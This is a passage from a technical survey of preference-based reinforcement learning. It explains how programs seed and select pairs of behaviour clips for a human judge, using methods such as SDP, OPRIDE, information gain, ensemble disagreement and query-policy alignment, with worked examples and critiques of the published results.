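In a separate experiment, DemPref with one demonstration and ten answers learned the weights as accurately as comparisons alone did with 30 answers in a driving simulation, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 in a task for a simulated robot arm. These savings apply to rewards with only a handful of features, and a neural reward model has far more parameters to fit.

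More demonstrations didn't always help. On the robot-arm task, three gave worse results than one, though still better than none. The researchers think this is because good demonstrations are hard to produce for the arm. Several poor demonstrations can make the learner confident in the wrong weights, which then have to be corrected using the judge's answers.

People may also demonstrate something other than what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite research in which people preferred an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. Comparisons can correct this if some of the clips show timid driving.

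Fifteen people also trained a physical robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. They used both DemPref, which learned from one demonstration and 15 preference queries, and a method that learned only from five demonstrations. They preferred DemPref and thought the robot did the task better with it. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard when giving demonstrations. The demonstration-only method sometimes gave so much weight to avoiding the obstacle that, in a new layout, the robot never tried to reach the goal. Participants didn't rate DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained that it took about 45 seconds to generate each query.

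### Recordings of poor behaviour

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task, while failed attempts are easy to collect. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) present Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), a way to use such attempts that needs no answers from the judge.

1. A program collects transitions from a poor policy. The main experiments used 50,000 steps of random actions, about half an hour of behaviour at the speed of the paper's videos.
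2. The program labels every transition with the lowest reward the task allows, such as zero.
3. The reward model learns to predict these labels by ordinary regression.
4. The labelled transitions go into the agent's replay buffer. The agent then acts and trains for 5,000 to 20,000 steps.
5. The behaviour from step 4 goes into the query pool, and the judge starts to answer. The original recordings stay out of the pool, so the judge doesn't spend time on them.

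An untrained reward model gives random behaviour arbitrary rewards, and the agent may learn to pursue them. After step 3, the model gives random behaviour a reward near zero. Its predictions for unfamiliar behaviour are still arbitrary, and when one happens to be higher, the agent can increase its reward by switching to that behaviour. This may be how step 4 changes the policy.

In a door-opening task, Muslimani and Taylor confirmed that the agent visited a different range of states after step 4, so the first clips differ from the recordings. But the clips may not differ more from one another, and the difference between clips is what makes a comparison informative.

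SDP was added to PEBBLE and three of its extensions and tested on nine simulated tasks, with five runs per setting and a perfect scripted teacher. The results below are for PEBBLE itself.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Cheetah running | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 350 | 753 |
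| Open a window | 200 | 34% | 54% |
| Unlock a door | 500 | 42% | 80% |
| Lock a door | 500 | 38% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Hammer a nail | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |

The first four rows show average return and the others show success rates. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of 36 comparisons across the four algorithms.

Muslimani and Taylor also report that SDP never significantly hurt performance, but their p-values seem to come from one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement. With RUNE, one of the PEBBLE extensions, SDP lowered success at locking a door from 62% to 40%, with a reported p-value of 0.79. A two-sided test, which can detect change in either direction, would give about 0.41, so this drop could easily be due to chance. Under two-sided tests, 20 of the 23 improvements would still be significant, whereas chance alone would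 produce about two at most.

The comparison with PEBBLE needs more caution. For fairness, the researchers also gave the random recordings to the other methods, for use by both the agent and the reward model. If those recordings entered the other methods' query pools, they may have hurt those methods' performance. With 50,000 random steps and 9,000 exploratory steps in the pool, a randomly drawn pair would consist of two random clips 72% of the time. Part of SDP's advantage could then come from not showing the judge these clips, which ordinary PEBBLE would not have shown either.

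In ablations on the walking and running tasks, pre-training the reward model and updating the agent worked better together than either did alone. Putting zero-labelled data in the buffer without the rest of the method gave an average return of 104 on the walking task, about a quarter of what full SDP achieved. Replacing the recordings with random numbers during reward pre-training also worsened results, so the reward model has to learn what real failures look like. Performance was worse with 5,000 recorded steps than with 15,000 or 50,000.

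SDP also significantly beat PEBBLE on final performance or learning speed in both tasks tested with human feedback. Sixteen participants, none of them authors of the paper, judged two-second clips of a swinging pendulum or a pole on a cart, with 40 or 48 queries per run. Twelve had a background in AI or machine learning, and the researchers had picked these tasks because they need few answers. Still, this is stronger evidence than most papers in the field offer, since fewer than half of the 45 studies in the researchers' own survey had tested their method on people other than the authors.

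### When the low label is wrong

The zero label is only a guess about quality. It was nearly right for random behaviour in the simulated walking and running tasks, where the true reward was close to zero. When Muslimani and Taylor gave the zero label to recordings of a fully trained running agent, SDP failed because the reward model had learned to assign zero reward to good running.

An intermediate test of SDP used recordings from related tasks with the same robot, such as standing for a robot that should walk. The policies that produced them scored about 15–20% of what a fully trained policy would score on the related task. SDP did about as well with these recordings as with random ones in all three tasks tested. Some useful behaviour can therefore carry the wrong label without much damage, but no experiment shows at what point mislabelling starts to do serious harm.

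Later answers can correct a wrong label if the program relabels the replay buffer, as PEBBLE does. Performance was worse when the labels stayed fixed at zero.

A uniform label also hides differences between failures. A recording in which the gripper brushes the drawer handle gets the same reward as one in which it shakes in a far corner. If the judge considers the first one progress, some of the judge's early answers have to restore a distinction that pre-training removed.

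SDP can even give the lowest label to behaviour that isn't the worst. People in the pendulum study were told to prefer a pole that hardly moves to one that whirls in circles. If the random recordings mostly show a pole that hardly moves, SDP treats the better of these two failures as the worst possible behaviour. This could be a serious problem for a robot that works near people, because standing still is often safer there than trying something new.

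Earlier tasks can supply preference data as well as recordings. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) trains a reward model on preference data from a family of earlier tasks, so that it can adapt to a new task after a few answers. The first queries can then rely on a reward model that reflects which differences mattered in those tasks. This helps if the new judge's preferences resemble the earlier ones, but could mislead the agent if they don't.

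### Choosing from a stored dataset

SDP uses stored data to prepare the agent before it acts again. In offline learning, the agent never acts during training, so the program can only choose clips from the stored data.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, tried to learn tasks in this way with only ten answers. Their program trains several reward models on the answers so far. For each one, it trains a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. It then picks the pair of clips whose relative value the value functions disagree about most:

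disagreement = | (V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B)) |.

Suppose the first value function gives clip A a value of 8 and clip B a value of 3, and the second gives them 2 and 7. The first function's value is 6 higher for A and 4 lower for B, so the disagreement is |6 − (−4)|, or 10, and the judge's answer will show which function is closer to the truth. If the values were instead 8 and 7 under the first function and 2 and 1 under the second, the disagreement would be zero, because both functions would rate A higher by 1 despite differing by 6 on each clip.

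Using values instead of immediate rewards makes the program less likely to ask questions whose answers can't change the best policy, such as which of two ways of falling is worse.

After the last answer, the program labels all the stored data with the learned rewards and trains a policy on it. Where the value estimates disagree strongly, it gives less weight to future rewards, so that the policy doesn't rely on returns that may exist only in the reward model.

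With ten answers per task, OPRIDE averaged a normalised score of 65 on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 57 for the best competing method. The paper reports the average as 65, but the ten scores it lists average 67. On six maze tasks, OPRIDE averaged 57 and the best competing method averaged 53.

An ablation on seven robot-arm tasks isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen, since all three versions discounted future rewards in the same way. The average score was 58 with random pairs, 57 with pairs chosen by ordinary reward disagreement and 83 with pairs chosen by OPRIDE's rule. About two thirds of OPRIDE's lead over random pairs came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping an object.

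The contents of the store help explain how ten answers could be enough. About 5% of the data came from slightly disturbed runs of a scripted policy. If only those runs showed competent behaviour, and each clip had a 5% chance of coming from them, a random pair would have a 9.5% chance of contrasting competent behaviour with other behaviour. Ten random pairs would then have about a 37% chance of including no such contrast. A good selection rule can ensure that one is included, but only because the store already contains competent clips.

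Part of the score also doesn't depend on the judge. Offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so even a meaningless reward can lead to reasonable results. When Yang and colleagues set every reward to zero on seven tasks, the average score was 37, compared with 60 for OPRIDE. In one pushing task, ten answers added almost nothing, with a score of 57.5 for zero reward and 59.1 for OPRIDE. The answers made a large difference in the sweeping task, where the score rose from 29 to 78.5.

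This approach takes little of the judge's time, but it takes a lot of effort to collect a store of data that contains good behaviour, and a lot of computation to retrain the value functions after each answer while the judge waits.

### Answers from an earlier judge

An existing dataset may contain old comparisons as well as trajectories. The comparisons save time only if the learner has an estimate of how reliable they are, since whoever gave them may have misunderstood the task.

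*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues) describes the earlier judge's competence with two numbers. The number λ measures how close the judge's idea of the reward is to the true reward, and β measures how consistently the judge acts on that idea. If the true weight on a feature is 1 and λ = 1, the judge's weight has a standard deviation of 1 around the true value, so it has the wrong sign 16% of the time. With λ = 10, this almost never happens.

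As with position bias, collecting more answers averages out random errors but not systematic ones. If the judge is consistently wrong about something, more answers make the learner more confident in the same error.

Posterior sampling for preference learning uses the old answers to assign probabilities to possible rewards, giving those answers less weight if the judge who provided them was less competent. It also keeps probabilities for how the environment works. To collect new comparisons, it builds on top-two sampling, which compares two candidates that could each still be the best. When the old answers leave much uncertain, the two sampled candidates tend to differ a lot, so the new judge sees contrasting behaviour. As the probabilities narrow, the clips become more alike.

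The method needs values for λ and β, which are hard to know when the judge is no longer available. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* therefore includes a procedure for estimating them. In an ablation in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), performance fell as the assumed λ moved further from its true value, but the method still beat two others. The true value was 1,000, which describes a judge with almost perfect knowledge of the reward. Misestimating λ for such a judge is probably less harmful than trusting a judge who was badly wrong.

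### Imagined clips

A stored dataset can also train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. A program can then use the model to simulate clips of behaviour that no robot has yet performed and show them to the judge. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* that this approach required far fewer interactions with the environment than methods without such a model. It is also safer, because a simulated fall can't damage a robot.

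The imagined clips are a by-product of planning. The planner simulates many action sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, generates new sequences close to them and repeats this several times. Candidates from the last iteration are too alike to make good queries. If each iteration halves the spread, candidates in the sixth iteration differ by 1/32 as much as those in the first. When differences are small, the information in a comparison grows roughly with the square of the difference, so a typical pair from the sixth iteration would yield about a thousandth as much information as one from the first.

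Candidates from earlier iterations are more varied, and using them requires no further simulation. However, the judge sees only what the model predicts. If the model's training data includes no examples of the gripper touching a drawer, the model may show the gripper passing straight through the handle, and the agent will learn little about real drawers from the judge's answer about that clip.

### Two answers from a language model

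Unlike an agent that starts with random movements, a language model trained on large amounts of text gives fluent and usually on-topic answers from the start, so people can judge them. But two answers to the same prompt may say almost the same thing in slightly different words.

Suppose the judge's reward for a model's answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 0.3. Two random answers then differ by 0.34 on average, and at that gap a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better one 58% of the time. The best and worst of 16 answers differ by about 1.06, which raises this to 74%. Generating the 14 extra answers costs far less than a person's time. But finding the best and worst requires a score for each answer, and before the first comparison there is no reward model to provide one. Until then, the program can only look for differences that don't depend on preferences,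 such as those in content, length or the network's internal features. The Fisher information rules that Shen and colleagues tested use such internal features.

A comparison can be more useful when the worse answer is not the worst one available. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled many answers per prompt and scored them with an existing reward model. They then trained language models directly on pairs of better and worse answers, testing all 21 combinations of seven positions in the range of scores. The common practice of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest gave worse results as the number of samples grew. Across four models, taking the worse answer from about two standard deviations below the mean worked better. The lowest-scoring of many samples may be broken text, and a model learns little from training to avoid text it almost never writes.

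Training on preferences can make later pairs more alike. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, tried to prevent this by choosing, for each prompt, a good but unusual answer as the preferred one and a poor but common answer as the rejected one. The resulting models produced 45.6% more varied attributes when inventing characters and 74.6% more varied stories, with quality ratings similar to those of standard methods. The experiment didn't test whether a judge's next comparisons became more informative, though more varied answers should help.

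Both studies examine how to choose training pairs when a score is already available. They are less informative about the first comparisons for a new kind of preference, when no reward model exists yet to rank the answers.

### Behaviour that the starting data leaves out

With any of these shortcuts, the starting data may leave some behaviours out of the query pool, and the judge's answers then can't show whether the judge wants them. If every recording shows a robot yanking a drawer open, the judge can choose the quickest yank but can't reveal a preference for opening it gently.

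Yang and colleagues quantify this risk with a bound on the reward lost when learning from a fixed dataset. The bound has three parts. One shrinks as the judge answers more questions. The other two shrink only as the dataset grows, and are larger when it covers the best policy poorly. One of these two depends on C, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the dataset. If the best policy spends 20% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data, C is at least 200, and keeping this part of the bound as low as it would be with C = 1 takes at least 200 times as much data. If the state is missing altogether, the bound places no limit on the loss, however many questions the judge answers.

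Methods that keep producing new behaviour are not limited to their starting data. The agents of Ibarz and colleagues could improve on their demonstrators, SDP's agents move beyond the poor recordings, and posterior sampling continues to explore. But the starting data still affects what they explore first. An agent that has learned to imitate one way of opening a drawer will mostly produce small variations on it, and its reward model will learn little about other behaviour.

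Language models can in principle write any answer, but in practice the same limit applies. Suppose a user would most like the model to ask a clarifying question, but it does this only once in 1,000 attempts. Then only about ten of 5,000 random pairs will contain such an answer. The program could prompt the model for these answers, but someone first has to think of them.

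## Choosing which pairs to show

Even a small pool of clips contains far more pairs than a judge can compare. Bıyık and colleagues had 500,000 candidate pairs to choose from, but limited each selection rule they tested to 15 questions per person. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large problems. Practical programs therefore score each candidate pair and pick the best ones, looking only one question or one batch ahead.

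### The main selection rules

| Rule | How the program picks pairs |
|---|---|
| Uniform | At random |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several reward models predict the judge's answer, and the program picks the pairs with the highest variance between predictions |
| Predictive entropy | One prediction per pair, and the program picks the pairs closest to 50% |
| Coverage | The program spreads its choices out, so that every candidate pair is close to a chosen one |
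| Hybrid | Disagreement or entropy produces a shortlist, and coverage picks from it |
| Volume removal | The program picks the pair whose answer should rule out as much of the probability of the candidate rewards as possible |
| Information gain | The program picks the pair whose answer should reduce the uncertainty about the reward the most |

Lee and colleagues compared the first five rules in B-Pref. Every rule except uniform selection starts with a larger random batch of pairs than needed and narrows it down. Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain for rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

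Choosing pairs by disagreement requires reward models that differ from each other. Christiano and colleagues trained each network on a different random sample of the judge's answers, drawn with replacement, so each sample repeated some answers and omitted others. PEBBLE and B-Pref used three networks. PEBBLE normally chose its queries by entropy and used disagreement and uniform selection only for comparison.

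In an invented example, three reward models predict the probability that the judge will prefer clip A in each of five pairs. The entropy and volume columns use the average of the three predictions.

| Pair | Predictions | Disagreement (variance) | Entropy (bits) | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Small difference | 0.67, 0.50, 0.33 | 0.019 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
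| Large difference, models split | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.107 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Likely winner, one model less sure | 0.99, 0.99, 0.70 | 0.019 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Likely winner, models agree | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0 |

Disagreement and information gain both favour the pair on which the models are split, while entropy and volume removal score that pair the same as a pair of identical clips. But disagreement gives equal scores to the pair with a small difference and the pair with a likely winner, even though an answer about the second provides about 2.5 times as much information because the judge's choice is less random.

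### What coverage spreads out

Coverage sampling greedily picks pairs that are far from those already chosen, without using the reward model. B-Pref joins the states of both clips in each pair into one vector and measures the distance between these vectors.

This makes the pairs differ from one another, but not the two clips within a pair. Suppose a pool contains only clips of a robot moving left (−1) or right (+1). The four possible pairs, (−1, −1), (−1, +1), (+1, −1) and (+1, +1), form the corners of a square. If the program starts with (−1, −1), the furthest candidate is (+1, +1), so the judge compares two clips of the robot moving left and then two of it moving right. Neither comparison shows which direction the judge prefers. If the program starts with (−1, +1), the furthest candidate is (+1, −1), which is the same comparison in reverse order.

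Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their distance counts a pair and its reverse as different, but they expect this to matter little because a random batch rarely contains the same two clips in both orders. It could matter more if the pool contains only a few kinds of behaviour. The distance also compares clips step by step, so it can be large for two clips of the same gait if one starts half a stride later.

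Hybrid rules address repetition within a batch. A program that asks 200 questions per round has to choose them all before the reward model can learn from any of the answers. The 200 highest-scoring pairs may be near-copies of each other, and a label on the second copy adds much less information than a label on the first. Choosing pairs for coverage from a shortlist of uncertain ones can remove some of this repetition.

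### Why two identical clips are an optimum of volume removal

Volume removal starts with a probability for each candidate reward. When the judge answers, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer if the candidate were correct. The resulting values add up to less than 1, and the difference is the volume removed.

The right-or-left robot from the earlier example shows what can go wrong. The learner gives each direction a probability of 0.5.

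- If the two clips are identical, both candidates gave the judge's answer a probability of 0.5. The products are 0.25 and 0.25, so the answer removes a volume of 0.5. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 again, and the learner has learned nothing.
- If clip A ends 3 m further right and the judge picks it, the products are 0.476 and 0.024. The answer again removes a volume of 0.5, but after rescaling, the learner is 95.3% sure that the judge wants the robot to go right.

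The program counts the volume before rescaling, so it can't tell these two cases apart.

The general proof is short. Let P(A) be the average probability, over all candidate rewards, that the judge picks A, and P(B) the same for B. The expected volume removed is

1 − P(A)² − P(B)² = 2 · P(A) · P(B).

Since P(A) and P(B) add up to 1, the volume removal score is at most 0.5, which it reaches when both probabilities are 0.5. Two identical clips always meet this condition, so no pair can score higher than a clip compared with itself. Volume removal also ranks pairs in the same order as the entropy of the average prediction, since both depend only on how close P(A) is to 0.5.

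Information gain avoids this problem because it subtracts the randomness of the judge's choice, so identical clips score zero, the lowest possible value. It takes no more computation than volume removal because both use the same predicted probabilities.

Earlier researchers had nevertheless reported good results with volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues attribute these results to the search failing to find the true optimum. Because the optimisation is difficult, the search usually stops at a local optimum, a pair that scores better than similar pairs but not necessarily best overall, and this pair may be informative.

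Letting the judge answer "about equal" also helps, because the volume then depends on three possible answers. Identical clips are no longer the best query, but with the tie formula given earlier and δ = 1, they still score 0.642, which is 96% of the maximum of 0.667.

### A guarantee that did not hold

Both rules choose one question at a time, which could lead to a poor sequence. Bıyık and colleagues claimed in 2019 to have proved that choosing this way by information gain produces a sequence close to the best possible. The proof relied on diminishing returns, meaning that a question is worth less the more the learner already knows. They state in their longer 2020 paper that information gain has no such guarantee, because diminishing returns don't hold after every possible answer.

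The right-or-left robot example shows why, since a surprising answer there makes the next question more informative. After one answer about the 3 m pair, the learner assigns 95.3% probability to one direction, and a similar question would provide 0.16 bits of information on average. If the judge's next answer contradicts the first, that probability falls back to 50%, and a third question would provide 0.72 bits on average.

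Volume removal has a guarantee of this kind, but it covers only the amount of volume removed. A comparison can remove volume without teaching the learner anything, as with the identical clips.

### What simulated and real users did

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on 100 simulated users with random preferences, in four environments: a simple mathematical system, a driving simulation, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true weights in direction. Information gain learned faster in all four environments, whether or not users could answer "about equal".

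The counts of wrong and "about equal" answers in this work also come from simulated users. Volume removal led to clearly more wrong answers than information gain, especially in the early questions. But information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random pairs, so its questions seem easy mostly because the ones from volume removal were hard.

The "about equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers. To test whether the tie answers themselves were useful, the researchers reran the simulations and discarded every question that ended in a tie. Learning got worse in the driving, tossing and robot-arm tasks and hardly changed in the mathematical system. Offering the option also helped when each user had a different threshold for noticing a difference and the program didn't know those thresholds.

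These users answered according to the same formula that the program used to predict their answers. The counts therefore show that the method works if people behave as the formula assumes, but real people may not.

In the studies with people, participants had to choose one of the two clips, so there were no "about equal" answers to count. Nobody could count wrong answers either, because the participants' true rewards were unknown. Participants gave the ease ratings described earlier and also said whether they could tell the two clips apart. They reported significantly fewer indistinguishable pairs with information gain in the driving and tossing tasks, but the difference was not significant for the physical robot arm.

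At the end of the driving and tossing studies, participants also watched one behaviour optimised for each learned reward. In both studies, they significantly preferred the behaviour from the reward learned using information gain. This result matters more than the ease ratings, because a rule could produce easy questions that teach little.

The comparison had few participants, and they ranked the features by importance before they started, to help them answer consistently. This may have made all the choices easier than in normal use. The studies also compared information gain only with volume removal, so they don't show whether people would prefer information gain to random pairs or ensemble disagreement.

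### The mixed record of uncertainty rules

Information gain is harder to apply to a large neural reward model, so most deep reinforcement learning systems choose pairs by disagreement or entropy instead. These methods do not consistently outperform random selection.

| Study | Task | Disagreement or entropy compared with random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots and Atari games | Disagreement did worse on some tasks |
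| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Four-legged walking | Better |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Two-legged walking, cheetah running | No extra gain |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Closing a drawer, opening a window | Little difference |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Four harder robot-arm tasks | Generally better |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref | Four-legged walking | Better |
| Yang and colleagues | Seven robot-arm tasks with stored data | Disagreement about the same |

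Christiano and colleagues call disagreement a crude approximation. They would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of information.

In PEBBLE, the rules helped mainly on the harder tasks. One reason may be that random pairs were already good enough on the easier ones. PEBBLE's agents did about as well with 1,400 answers as agents trained on the true reward, which left little room for better queries to help. Batch size may also have mattered. With this budget, the program asked 140 questions per round on the two-legged walker and the cheetah, but only 70 on the four-legged robot, so it could update its uncertainty estimates twice as often per answer on the task where uncertainty helped.

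The B-Pref experiments on the four-legged walker used ten runs per rule, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. Disagreement and entropy did better than the other rules. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to choose pairs. The coverage result is weak evidence against varied clips, because the rule doesn't select for contrast within a pair. All the agents had also explored before the first query, so even random selection drew on a fairly varied pool.

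The uncertainty rules led to more ties but also to better agents. In Atari games, two clips often both earn zero reward, and the scripted teacher calls a tie. Christiano and colleagues had earlier considered such ties quite informative as long as they are not too common.

### Does disagreement favour close pairs?

Mu and colleagues argue that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement tends to select clips that people can't tell apart. They assume that the ensemble's members estimate each clip's total reward correctly on average, with normally distributed random errors that have the same variance c for every clip. Under these assumptions, the members disagree more about which clip the judge prefers as the true difference in total reward gets smaller.

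A rough calculation shows how strong the effect is. If the errors for the two clips are independent, the predicted gap has a variance of 2c. The Bradley-Terry curve turns this gap into a probability p, and the slope of the curve is p(1 − p). For small errors, the variance of the predicted probabilities is therefore approximately

disagreement ≈ 2c · [p(1 − p)]².

This gives a score of 0.125c for two equally good clips, 0.077c for a gap of 1 and 0.004c for a gap of 3. The first score is about 31 times the last. The curve is steepest in the middle, so the same error in the reward changes the prediction most when the clips are close in reward.

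The assumption of equal errors is doubtful, because reward models usually make larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour. Suppose three networks predict gaps of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 between two familiar clips that are equally good. For another pair, which includes an unfamiliar clip and has a true gap of 3, they predict gaps of 0, 3 and 6. The variance of the predicted probabilities is 0.010 for the familiar pair and 0.050 for the unfamiliar one. Choosing the pair with the most disagreement would therefore select the one with the larger gap, which is also easier to judge.

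The errors for two clips can also be correlated. If the clips are nearly identical, each network makes nearly the same error on both, so the errors cancel and all the networks predict a gap close to zero. Disagreement is then low. Unlike volume removal, disagreement therefore doesn't favour identical clips, though it may still favour clips that look different but are about equally good.

### Why the choice of teacher matters

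Such pairs can be useful or harmful, depending on how the judge answers them. This may explain why choosing pairs by disagreement did well in B-Pref but less well in Mu and colleagues' experiments.

| Scripted teacher | Answer when there is little to choose between the clips | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | The better clip, however small the gap | Correct order, but an exaggerated gap |
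| Tie-giving (B-Pref) | A tie | Learns that the difference hardly matters |
| Coin-flipping (Mu and colleagues) | A random choice | Learns from noise |

When two trajectories differ only in something irrelevant, a teacher that picks between them at random can give the reward model a false preference, while a teacher that reports a tie teaches it that their rewards are equal. A rule that seeks out such pairs is therefore efficient if the teacher reports ties, but collects noisy labels if the teacher picks at random.

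People probably fall between these two teachers. In their labelling experiment, Mu and colleagues found more errors on closer pairs, so a person who has to choose will sometimes behave like the coin-flipping teacher, while a person with an "about equal" button can behave more like the tie-giving one. Disagreement and entropy should therefore work better when people have such a button and the program learns from the ties instead of discarding them.

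This explanation combines results from separate papers, which also differed in their tasks, pre-training and budgets. A proper test would run the same rules on the same tasks with both teachers.

### Rules that also look for visible differences

S-EPOA, the method of Mu and colleagues, adds distinguishability to the score. To select queries, it reuses the small network that predicts each skill's reward.

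1. It draws random pairs of clips together with the skills that produced them.
2. For each pair, it calculates the difference between the two skills' estimated rewards.
3. It calculates the ensemble's disagreement about the pair.
4. It rescales both numbers to lie between 0 and 1.
5. It picks the pair with the highest value of (1 + skill gap) × (1 + disagreement).

A pair with a skill gap of 0.6 and a disagreement of 0.6 scores 2.56, while the most uncertain pair in the batch scores only 2 if its skills earn the same reward. A pair with the largest skill gap and no disagreement between the reward models also scores 2. That is higher than the 1.96 of a pair with 0.4 on both measures, so the rule can still rank a pair with an obvious answer above a moderately informative one.

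With the improved rule, the share of distinguishable queries rose from 33% to 48% on the cheetah task, but only from 25% to 29% on four-legged running. More than half of the selected pairs were still hard to tell apart on both tasks.

The scripted teacher in these experiments also suits the rule unusually well. Whether it answers at random depends on the difference in reward between the two full trajectories, which is what the skill gap estimates. A rule that seeks large skill gaps will therefore avoid most of the teacher's random answers. People watching a 1.5-second clip don't know how the rest of the trajectory went, so their errors depend more on what the clip shows. The rule's advantage over other rules could therefore be smaller with human teachers.

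*CLARIFY* (2025), a method for learning from stored data, uses the judge's answers to train a network that turns each clip into a point in an embedding space. The training aims to place clips far apart if the judge could clearly distinguish them. The method then uses rejection sampling to pick pairs, drawing them at random and discarding those that are likely to be ambiguous. It did better than the methods it was compared with, both on benchmarks with imperfect scripted teachers and with human judges. Because the embedding depends on earlier answers, it can't help choose the first pairs.

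Bıyık and colleagues took a simpler approach that needs no earlier answers. They subtracted a cost from the information gain of each query, and made the cost lower when the clips differ mainly in one feature:

cost = ε − largest feature difference + second-largest feature difference.

The constant ε sets the general cost of asking. A pair that differs by 3 units in distance and 0.5 in height has a cost of ε − 2.5, while a pair that differs by 3 and 2.8 has a cost of ε − 0.2. The first pair should be easier to interpret, because the judge doesn't have to weigh one feature against another.

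With a cost for each question, the program can also stop once no remaining question is worth its cost. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this stopping rule is optimal if the program chooses questions by information gain. Their proof assumes that the best question available later can't be better than the best one available now, which is reasonable for a fixed set of candidates but not for an agent that is still learning. If every pair in an untrained agent's pool is worth 0.002 bits and a question costs the equivalent of 0.01, the program would stop before asking anything. It would be sensible to let the agent explore and then check again.

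### Choosing before there are any answers

Before the first answer, as Verma and Kambhampati (2023) also point out, disagreement reflects only the random initialisation of the networks.

Even before training, the disagreement scores partly reflect how different two clips are. An untrained network gives similar rewards to similar inputs, so its predicted gap tends to be small for similar clips and larger for different ones. Suppose three untrained networks predict gaps of −1, 0.5 and 1 for two very different clips, and −0.1, 0.05 and 0.1 for two similar ones. The variance of the predicted probabilities is 0.039 for the different clips and 0.0005 for the similar ones. Disagreement would therefore tend to select contrasting pairs, which the learner needs at this stage. But it measures contrast in the network's inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, and the judge may not be able to see these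 differences or care about them.

Predictive entropy, by contrast, tends to favor similar clips, which are the least informative. If an untrained network predicts a gap of 1 for the different clips and 0.1 for the similar ones, their entropies are 0.84 and 0.998 bits, so the rule would pick the similar clips. Random selection is therefore safer than entropy for the first batch.

Information gain can be useful from the first question if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Bıyık and colleagues' program started with a wide range of possible weights and could calculate which pairs would distinguish between them. Each set of weights described something a person might want, such as more speed or more distance from an obstacle. The random weights of an untrained neural network don't describe preferences in this way.

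Another solution is to start with some labelled comparisons, as *PreferenceEKF* (2026) does before it begins to choose its own queries. Those first pairs still have to be chosen without a trained reward model.

A program could instead choose the first pairs for contrast alone, matching clips from different skills or from distant parts of the state space that the agent explored. It could then switch to an uncertainty rule once the judge has answered a batch. For later rounds, policy-aligned selection and SENIOR add other criteria suited to an agent that is already learning. All of these methods select from an existing pool of clips, so they cannot supply a contrast the pool lacks.

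The ablations in Christiano et al., PEBBLE and B-Pref compared selection rules over whole training runs, so they don't isolate the effect of choosing the first batch well. B-Pref also varied the size of that batch, using one schedule with twice as many initial queries and fewer later, and another with half as many initial queries and more later. With the total budget fixed and a perfect teacher, neither schedule brought a large gain in most environments. But the agents had already explored, and the teacher judged even close pairs correctly, so the size of the first batch could matter more when the agent hasn't explored and the judge is human.

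## Keeping queries useful as the agent improves

Early exploration fills the query pool with varied clips, and many of them stay there after the agent improves. A walking robot's pool may still contain falls, crawls and spins that its current policy would never generate. If the judge compares two of those old clips, the answer makes the reward model more accurate about behaviour the agent no longer produces. Kaufmann and colleagues consider such queries wasteful and suggest favouring clips close to the current policy.

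The agent's current behaviour can make up a small part of the query pool. A common setting of PEBBLE draws queries from the last 100 trajectories. If only the latest ten show current behaviour, a random pair of clips has about a 1% chance of showing it in both and an 81% chance of showing it in neither. Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement doesn't solve this, because the reward models' predictions may differ most on behaviour the agent has abandoned.

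### Query-policy misalignment

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) named the problem and demonstrated it with a small navigation task. An agent has to get from (1, 1) to (10, 10) as fast as possible, moving at most one unit along each axis per step. The true reward is the negative distance to the goal. A scripted teacher answers only eight queries, one at a time, about five-step clips.

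The researchers ran PEBBLE on this task with three rules for selecting queries: random pairs, ensemble disagreement, and pairs from the agent's most recent behaviour. Clips chosen at random or by disagreement typically lay outside the area the current policy visited. The agent learned fastest when queries showed its recent behaviour. The reward learned this way differed from the true one but discouraged detours more strictly, so it was a better guide to the goal.

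Their method, query-policy alignment (QPA), changes PEBBLE in four ways.

1. The program keeps a separate buffer of the latest trajectories, usually ten.
2. It draws pairs for the judge at random from this buffer, so it needs only one reward model instead of an ensemble.
3. It cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each judged pair and gives them the same label.
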